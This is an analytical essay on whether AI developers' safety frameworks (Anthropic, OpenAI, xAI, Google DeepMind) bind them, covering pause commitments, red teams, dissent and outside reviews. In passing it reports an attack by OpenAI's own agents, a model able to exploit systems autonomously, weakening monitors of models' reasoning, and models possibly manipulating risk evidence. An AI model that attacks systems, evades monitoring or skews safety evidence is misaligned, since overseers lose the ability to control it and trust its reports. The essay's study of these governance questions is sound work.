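When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial had also been inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such trials ended. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. It added that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone, and cited the research organization RAND, which had described the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

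Its main argument was that if a careful company paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is the situation in the payoff table, and Anthropic declined to be the company that pauses alone. Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause.

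Critics called the change a broken promise. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding, and that people had chosen jobs because of it. These critics could accept changes to the details, but not the removal of the requirement to stop.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replied that a voluntary pause had never been a main aim. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and had wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, to test rules that governments could later adopt, and to create agreement about the risks. He noted that the early proposals included exit clauses. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and wished it had not given that impression, but he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what. He thought that protecting models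 from governments within the next two years would probably require a pause, perhaps of years, which would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, but his reasons can still be judged on their merits.

The text supports Karnofsky about the exit clause, but Anthropic removed the promise instead of using the clause. To use it, Anthropic would have had to identify a rival that was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before the exception applied. Karnofsky replies that waiting had drawbacks, because staff were already planning around requirements that the company could not meet and, in his view, should not try to meet alone.

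Whether this broke a promise depends on what Anthropic had promised. Anthropic followed its own procedure, under which the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it explained the change publicly. But someone who took a job there because Anthropic had said it would pause at a certain point has still lost the commitment they relied on.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to see it more favorably. They argue that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They think the last was best. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Their main worries were that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also thought Anthropic could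 have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

They describe the change most clearly as a different starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if its rivals are careful or far behind. The two policies could lead to the same result if companies have good information about one another, but when information is poor, as Anthropic admits it often will be, the result depends on the starting point.

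### Was this intervention avoidance?

Anthropic's old incentive closely resembles the loan officers', because in both cases the people who judged whether a threshold had been crossed would have had to bear the consequences of saying yes. But McNamara and colleagues found that officers acted on the incentive, while Anthropic's account shows only that the incentive existed. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards without being sure they were necessary, which is the opposite of avoidance. However, the company could bear the burden of those safeguards, but not that of a pause lasting several years.

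Anthropic also differs from a loan officer in that it made its own rule. A loan officer could not abolish the bank's monitoring, so she could escape it only by giving a loan a better rating. Anthropic could change its rule openly, and did, which is more honest than giving a misleading assessment. But if a bank similarly stopped transferring bad loans so that its officers would report them, it would learn more about its loans while doing less about them.

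If fear of having to pause had made Anthropic less candid, the company should have become more willing to report danger after February, and it did. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. The company did not plan to release a stronger model it had built, but it was not slowing development broadly.

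Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared in a November 10 filing that it had met its threshold for AI research. The company can meet this threshold if it observes AI doubling the pace at which its models improve, or expects AI to do so. It based the decision on expectations for future models, not observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because one was about a single model and the other about the company's overall progress.

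In August, Anthropic estimated that research had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. It thought it was plausible that the threshold had been crossed by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the answer depended on judgment. If crossing the threshold had meant a pause, a company's report of a figure just below it would be hard to trust.

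Better models could also explain the growing readiness to report danger, since Anthropic had more to report by November. But the company did make the declaration, and it acted before all the evidence was in, which is useful when benchmarks show an acceleration only after it has happened. Zinner notes that he could find no separate announcement of the decision, and that readers can't check the decision because the forecasts behind it are mostly secret.

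Meeting the threshold called for ambitious security research, systematic tests of the models' behavior, and records of all critical development work that AI would search for signs of trouble, but it did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The delay to the next model came three weeks later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if the model's safety and security have not improved enough by January. So the company did slow down after dropping its promise to pause, but it chose the length and conditions of the delay itself.

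The new goals have had some success. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic lists a goal it set in February 2026, to find weaknesses in its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the outsiders it pays for finding them. It was only moderately confident of meeting its deadline of January 1, 2027, but declared the goal complete on October 6. This supports Karnofsky's view that companies work hardest toward targets that are ambitious but achievable. However, Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded, and the example doesn't show what effect such targets have when safety requires a sacrifice the company considers too great.

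Anthropic has also kept adjusting its thresholds. It revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times between April and July, reaching version 3.4 on July 8. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for both AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. Some of these changes clarified vague wording, which a young policy needs. But outsiders can't easily hold the company to a threshold that changes several times a year, even if every change is an improvement.

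### OpenAI and the "Critical" rating

In April 2025 OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets two main levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and it promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet that standard. An internal group of safety staff advises on these judgments, and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from the board's safety committee.

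The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is more demanding than Anthropic's position in a close race, because OpenAI starts with the stricter requirement and has to announce any exception. But OpenAI itself decides whether each condition has been met.

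GPT-6 Astra was the first test of the "Critical" rule. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work because Astra might have reached that level, and it also delayed the model's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, after concluding that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It published its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), two days later, and had released the model publicly by September 4.

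OpenAI released the model about four weeks after first warning that it might be critical, and a few days after confirming that it was. This does not clearly breach its commitment, because the company had promised to halt until it had adequate safeguards, not for a set time, and it acted in August before it was certain. OpenAI also did well at resisting intervention avoidance, since it declared the threshold crossed even though this interrupted its work. However, a recent attack by its own agents had already made the danger public. A company may also be less reluctant to admit that its model is good at hacking than a bank is to admit that a loan is bad, because a dangerous model is also an impressive product.

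It is harder to know whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's August plan relied partly on wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's report on Astra, such monitoring has become substantially less effective. OpenAI had other safeguards, and a weaker monitor may still be good enough, but OpenAI set that standard itself while wanting to release the model.

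One headline about the release, Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026), gave "years of research and big bets" as the reason OpenAI went ahead. If the phrase was meant as a reason, it would be a plain sunk-cost argument, but it may only have been a boast about how OpenAI built the model.

### xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI set a threshold that outsiders could check. In its risk management framework of August 2025, it said it would accept a model for release only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, whose published dishonesty rate was more than 70%. xAI explained that it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

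That may be a good reason to care less about the result, but the framework made no exception for programming models. A clear number made the problem easy to see but did not make xAI keep to the threshold, because nobody else could stop the release and the company appears to have faced almost no consequences for going ahead. The threshold was also lenient, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and pass.

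Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025. The framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them to give the company time to respond. In August 2025, the company judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think may have reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and added protections as a precaution. Early alerts may reduce intervention avoidance because the company first has to make a plan rather than stop.

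The company's internal councils review these plans. Google DeepMind also wrote that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since strict security at one company does little good if others are easy to steal from. It was the first of the three companies with conditions about rivals to attach one to so much of its framework. It still drew less criticism than Anthropic, perhaps because it had never seemed to promise an unconditional pause.

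### What makes a commitment bind?

| Company | Who judges the trigger? | Who can change the rule? | What if rivals are less careful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Chief executive and the officer for the policy, plus the board and trust if the case depends on rivals | Board, after consulting the trust | No duty to delay in a close race |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Leaders, advised by safety staff | OpenAI | May relax its rules after a public explanation |
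| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Internal councils | Google | May not adopt all the measures |
| xAI, August 2025 | xAI, though the honesty test is public | xAI | No exception for rivals in the honesty threshold |

All four companies decide for themselves whether their conditions for stopping have been met, and all four can rewrite their own rules. A board can hold a company to its commitment only if management can't persuade the board to waive it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

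A company will probably keep a promise if breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a delay costs $100 million a week and that breaking a promise to wait would cost $600 million in lost trust, staff and customers. The promise should then hold for up to six weeks. But if the company can amend the promise beforehand and lose only $200 million of goodwill, it should hold for only two weeks. A company could therefore keep a promise through several short pauses and abandon it the first time it required a long one.

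A promise to stop is easier to keep if rivals are bound too, because nobody loses ground when everyone has to stop. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could help with the problem of trust in the payoff table, since OpenAI would have less to fear from pausing if it knew that Anthropic would do the same. But OpenAI would have to be able to verify Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic would have to verify everyone else's. The promise would no longer apply if even one close competitor gave no strong evidence of safety.

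The case for flexibility is also strong. Anthropic wrote its first policy when its models could do little but chat, and some of what it wrote was wrong. It had set a threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own, but by 2024 it concluded that the abilities it had described didn't call for the safeguards attached to them. Keeping that rule would have taken staff time that could have reduced other dangers. A strict rule can also stop a company just before it finishes a protection that others would copy. Heath's over-strict budgets led to the same kind of mistake, and Henderson's participants made it when they switched strategies despite signs of improvement.

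Version 3.0 essentially replaced a plan to stop with a plan to deliberate about whether to stop. The experiments suggest this can be an improvement if the people deliberating are fair, but Anthropic's deliberations are led by people who chose the strategy and own much of the company. Anthropic reduced this problem somewhat by requiring its board and trust to approve a Risk Report when the argument for going ahead depends mainly on what rivals are doing.

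A company could keep more of both advantages by stopping automatically for a short, fixed period, deliberating during it, and having someone other than the project's leaders decide whether to restart. A false alarm would then delay the project by weeks rather than years, so staff would have less reason to avoid raising one. The company could still correct a bad rule, but promise that any change weakening it would take effect only after six months. Under such a promise, Anthropic would have had to drop its threshold for AI researchers well before its models came close to it, or remain bound by it for a while after they did.

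## Do red teams, dissenters and outside reviewers change decisions?

Whoever decides whether to restart a halted project needs to hear the case against restarting it. A red team is a group assigned to find faults in a system or plan by attacking it. Some red teams test the model, for instance by trying to get instructions for a weapon out of it. A decision red team instead challenges the choice to build or release the model, and would question the forecasts, the success criteria and the claim that rivals leave the company no alternative.

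### Which kind do AI companies run?

The red teams that companies describe in public mostly test models. In its April 2026 policy, Anthropic assigns red teams to look for ways around its models' safeguards and to test the methods it uses to audit the models' behavior. Its earlier security plans also called for outside experts to simulate break-ins. In 2023, OpenAI set up a network of outside experts to probe its models, and Google described a team that simulates attacks on AI systems.

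Anthropic comes closer to a decision red team when it prepares a Risk Report. Under the July version of the policy, it asks staff to look for weak methods and gaps in the draft's analysis. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy receive these criticisms before they decide, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive them afterwards. This makes it hard for an executive to claim later that nobody objected. But the critics comment on a report about risk, and the two people who decide how to respond also run the company or its policy.

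A red team that tests a model can do excellent work without affecting escalation. It reports faults to people who have usually already planned the release, and they fix what they can and continue. Suppose two red teams separately attack the same model. One finds 20 ways around its safeguards, the other finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. Engineers then fix all 35, and the product manager truthfully tells the board that the company has fixed every known flaw.

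But the second team found only half of the first team's 20 flaws. If it finds about half of all flaws, the model started with about 50, and about 15 remain. There are probably more, since some flaws are hard for any team to find. The manager and a critic of the release could each cite the same red-team results, and a company whose only red team tests the model may never hear the critic's interpretation. Finding a fault isn't always enough. Morton Thiokol's engineers warned their managers about the O-rings the night before Challenger's launch, but the launch went ahead.

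### Does it matter whether the dissenter means it?

Companies often appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a plan regardless of her own opinion. Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, pooled experiments on devil's advocates in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to one made better judgments than people who were not. This is the best evidence for the practice because it concerns the quality of judgments rather than the number of objections. However, the experiments mostly used business cases and prediction tasks, in which few participants had an earlier decision of their own to defend.

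The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-playing could replace real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how people want the benefits of dissent without the conflict and dislike it brings. In one of Nemeth's experiments, participants heard identical arguments from either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate, then listed their thoughts. The devil's advocate mainly prompted thoughts that supported the participants' original view.

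Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of solutions participants produced. The sincere dissenter did better than three versions of the devil's advocate, including one whom participants knew to agree with the position she was assigned. Being assigned the role therefore seems to weaken an argument even when the speaker believes it. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist in an interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, and that a sincere dissenter can free others to speak even when the dissenter is wrong.

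Sincere dissent is also preferable because whether a sincere critic objects is itself evidence about the plan. Suppose a quarter of a company's plans are bad, and a sincere critic objects to 60% of the bad plans and 20% of the good ones. Her objection raises the chance that a plan is bad from 25% to 50%, and her silence lowers it to about 14%. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so her objection leaves the chance at 25% unless her arguments contain something new.

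The Nemeth experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether anyone gave up a failing plan. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, came a little closer by measuring whether groups of three looked mainly for information that supported the option they favored. Real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used a similar design to study escalation itself, with groups of three deciding how to divide money between two alternatives.

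Both experiments recorded each person's preference before the group met, and companies could do the same. If each member of a release committee wrote down a recommendation before the meeting, the chair would know whether any of them really disagreed. If none did, the chair could invite someone who did, instead of assigning a colleague to pretend to disagree.

More disagreement doesn't always improve a team's performance. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of working teams and found that those with more conflict over their tasks tended to perform worse. In a larger 2012 review, de Wit and colleagues found that the average relationship was near zero, and more favorable in top management teams. These are correlations, and poor performance may cause the arguments. Still, they suggest that a company shouldn't judge its culture by how many arguments it has.

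Sincere dissenters also need to see the evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic promised to share its final, unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. By July it promised the unredacted version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the time of the share sale, so 200 is under 4% of the staff. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for the change, but it guaranteed fewer people enough information to find a mistake. The policy also lets staff report breaches anonymously and bars agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

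### Does imagining failure help?

In a premortem, people imagine that their plan has failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in a 2007 article, partly because it lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that people who imagine an event has already happened are 30% better at identifying the reasons for it.

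That study examined the explanations people gave, not whether they later made better decisions. It found that being certain of the outcome mattered more than imagining oneself looking back from the future. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the experiment did not test whether they would have abandoned a bad plan.

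A premortem could still be useful in an AI company because it is quick and produces specific predictions. If staff write in January that a release might fail because monitors miss what the model is doing, a director can check in June whether the monitors are missing it. But a list of objections does not by itself make anyone stop. In Simonson and Staw's experiment, writing out the pros and cons was not among the most effective remedies for escalation.

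### What can outside reviewers see, and can they delay anything?

Outside reviewers have no earlier decision to defend, at least until they have approved something. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The influence of such reviewers depends on who chooses them, what they see and whether decisions have to wait for their review.

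Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers good access. They receive the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law requires or that Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights, and they have 30 days to comment publicly. Neither the reviewing organization nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but since it revised the policy on April 29, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve its choice.

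The policy requires a review only if the report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information that outside experts would need. Williams and Freund considered this a very high bar. Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold as a company, which may make a required review more likely. The trust can also request a review at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi (2026), noted that the trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should for the next one.

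The policy doesn't let reviewers delay a model's release. They receive the report up to a week after the board and trust do, and Anthropic says only that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report. Since Risk Reports come every three to six months, not with each release, a model may already be in wide use when the review begins.

Government institutes are more independent in one respect, because the company doesn't choose or pay them. The British AI Security Institute decides what to test and often gets a model before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. But it depends on companies for this access. It is not a regulator, and when it set out its approach in 2024, it left release decisions to the developers. Its American counterpart also began testing under voluntary agreements, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. A company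 can therefore receive a worrying result and release the model anyway, though it would have to explain itself if the result became public.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. California and New York have similar laws but don't require an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor can see all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require her to read them on its premises and may forbid her to take notes. It must publish a redacted copy of her report within 30 days of receiving it.

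| Reviewer | Who picks them? | What do they see? | Can they delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewer under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Nearly the whole Risk Report | No |
| British AI Security Institute | The government, though companies grant access | Models before release, on agreed terms | No |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | The company | Unredacted safety documents and other necessary materials | No |

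The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't decide whether that framework is strict enough or whether a model should exist. If Anthropic kept releasing a model every 73 to 111 days, as it did between May 2025 and February 2026, three to five models would come out between audits. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor, so even a $3 million fine would be less than 0.6% of a year's revenue for them.

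The law bans financial ties and payments that depend on the result, to keep auditors from trying to please their clients, but a company can still choose an auditor with a lenient reputation and replace one who is too strict. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings.

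The new auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. It also took place under a regulator that could close a plant, and measuring smoke is easier than judging whether an AI model is safe. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that how a company's auditors are chosen and paid can affect both what they report and what the company does.

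### What did METR's review change?

In March, METR (2026) published an outside review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR read the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, asked more than two dozen questions, and agreed that the risk was very low.

A second review found more to criticize. Anthropic's February Risk Report had argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, so the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven employees chose "unlikely", the lowest answer available, but this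 covered any chance below 50%, so even an employee who put the chance at 45% would have counted as reassuring.

The other five gave different answers, and Anthropic asked them what they had meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

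Anthropic questioned only the five employees who gave worrying answers, so it scrutinized bad news more than good. This could reduce the number of worried employees but not increase it, because nobody asked the other eleven whether they had been too optimistic. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic may have asked for clarification simply because the answers surprised it. Following up with all 16 would have been fairer.

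METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate but its conclusion was right. METR relied on its own tests and on several months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a whole field of research. Anthropic could not have had that public record when it released the model on February 5. The release was probably safe on this count, though the published argument did not show that.

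METR's review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. METR began it on March 6 and published it on May 8, 92 days after the release. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, and it removed nothing from the review. METR hopes that future agreements will limit companies to redacting sensitive details. It expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and it recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. Those changes could improve the next decision.

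### Could AI models provide the challenge?

A company could also ask an AI model whether to continue a project. The model would have no shares to protect and could review every project without tiring. Models already do much of the research at frontier companies, so their tendencies may affect decisions even when nobody asks them for advice. Anthropic warns in its policy that very capable models may one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

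*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested whether o4-mini, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, escalates commitment. The study ran 6,500 trials using versions of Staw's investment task. When the model decided alone after bad results, it gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had made the first choice, and $5.18 million if it had inherited that choice. People in Dhanda and colleagues' replication gave more in both cases, $8.41 million and $6.99 million respectively. Responsibility for the first choice slightly reduced the amount the model gave, whereas it increased the amount people gave.

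In the next experiment, o4-mini advised an executive who had made the first investment. In 500 trials, it never supported his plan to put more money into the losing division, but it supported moving the money to the better division in only 12.6% of trials. After good results, it supported moving money away from the successful division in 85.8% of trials. Either the model gave strange advice or something went wrong in the scoring, so its lack of support for the executive's plan is not good evidence that it would be a sensible adviser.

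When two copies of the model discussed the decision, 46.2% of trials ended in escalation if one advised and the other decided, and 99.2% did if they decided together as equals. By contrast, no model deciding alone after its own choice had failed gave the division it had chosen more than $8 million of the $20 million. The figures for the pairs need checking, however. Barkett and colleagues report that the consumer division's average share of the money was also 46.2% in one condition and 99.2% in the other, yet they give an overall average of 48.7%. With about 250 trials in each condition, it should be about 73%.

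If the result holds, it fits the research on groups. Copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so they resemble a committee whose members all agreed before they met. A company that asked ten copies of its model to review a plan might learn little more than it would from asking one.

In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, he was getting divorced, and he had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget. There was no version without the personal pressures, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed or which of them mattered. The model may also have been writing what such a character would be expected to do. The result isn't evidence that models have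 career interests of their own, but it would still matter if a company told a model to act as the loyal manager of a project.

Barkett and colleagues tested only one model, and much more capable ones have come out since. Newer models could be better or worse in any of these roles, so a company would need to test the one it uses. It could describe the same project to separate copies of the model, once as the company's own and once as a competitor's. If the model recommends stopping only the competitor's project, the company should not rely on its advice. The company should also leave its leaders' preferred answer out of the prompt.

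### When has a challenge changed a decision?

In one documented case, a company's own safety review delayed a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, in September 2026 because it did not meet the company's safety standard. The reviewers had a standard to apply and reported before the release, when OpenAI could still wait. The timing also helped, because OpenAI had just paused training after the incidents with its agents. Safety staff who raised the same concern when there had been no recent incidents might have had more trouble persuading the company's leaders.

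Outside reviewers have stopped releases in other industries where the law gave them the power to. In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied for US approval to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration. The law at the time let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected, but Kelsey repeatedly rejected the application as incomplete. She asked for better evidence about the drug's general safety, then about nerve damage that doctors in Britain had reported, and later about its effects in pregnancy.

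Richardson-Merrell complained to Kelsey's superiors, but they supported her. In November 1961, doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Kelsey had not known about the birth defects when she first objected, but she could still protect the public because the company had to supply adequate evidence before it could sell the drug. The Challenger engineers were just as sincere and knew their equipment better than Kelsey knew the drug, but they had to prove the danger themselves, and their managers could overrule them.

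The power to delay can also do harm. A reviewer who delays a good drug leaves patients untreated, and few people will ever know which patients the drug would have saved. A reviewer of AI models with this power would sometimes hold back a useful model, and might grow too cautious because the public blames reviewers more for disasters than for delays. A company could reasonably ask for a deadline like Kelsey's 60 days, and the public could reasonably object to the company choosing its own reviewer.
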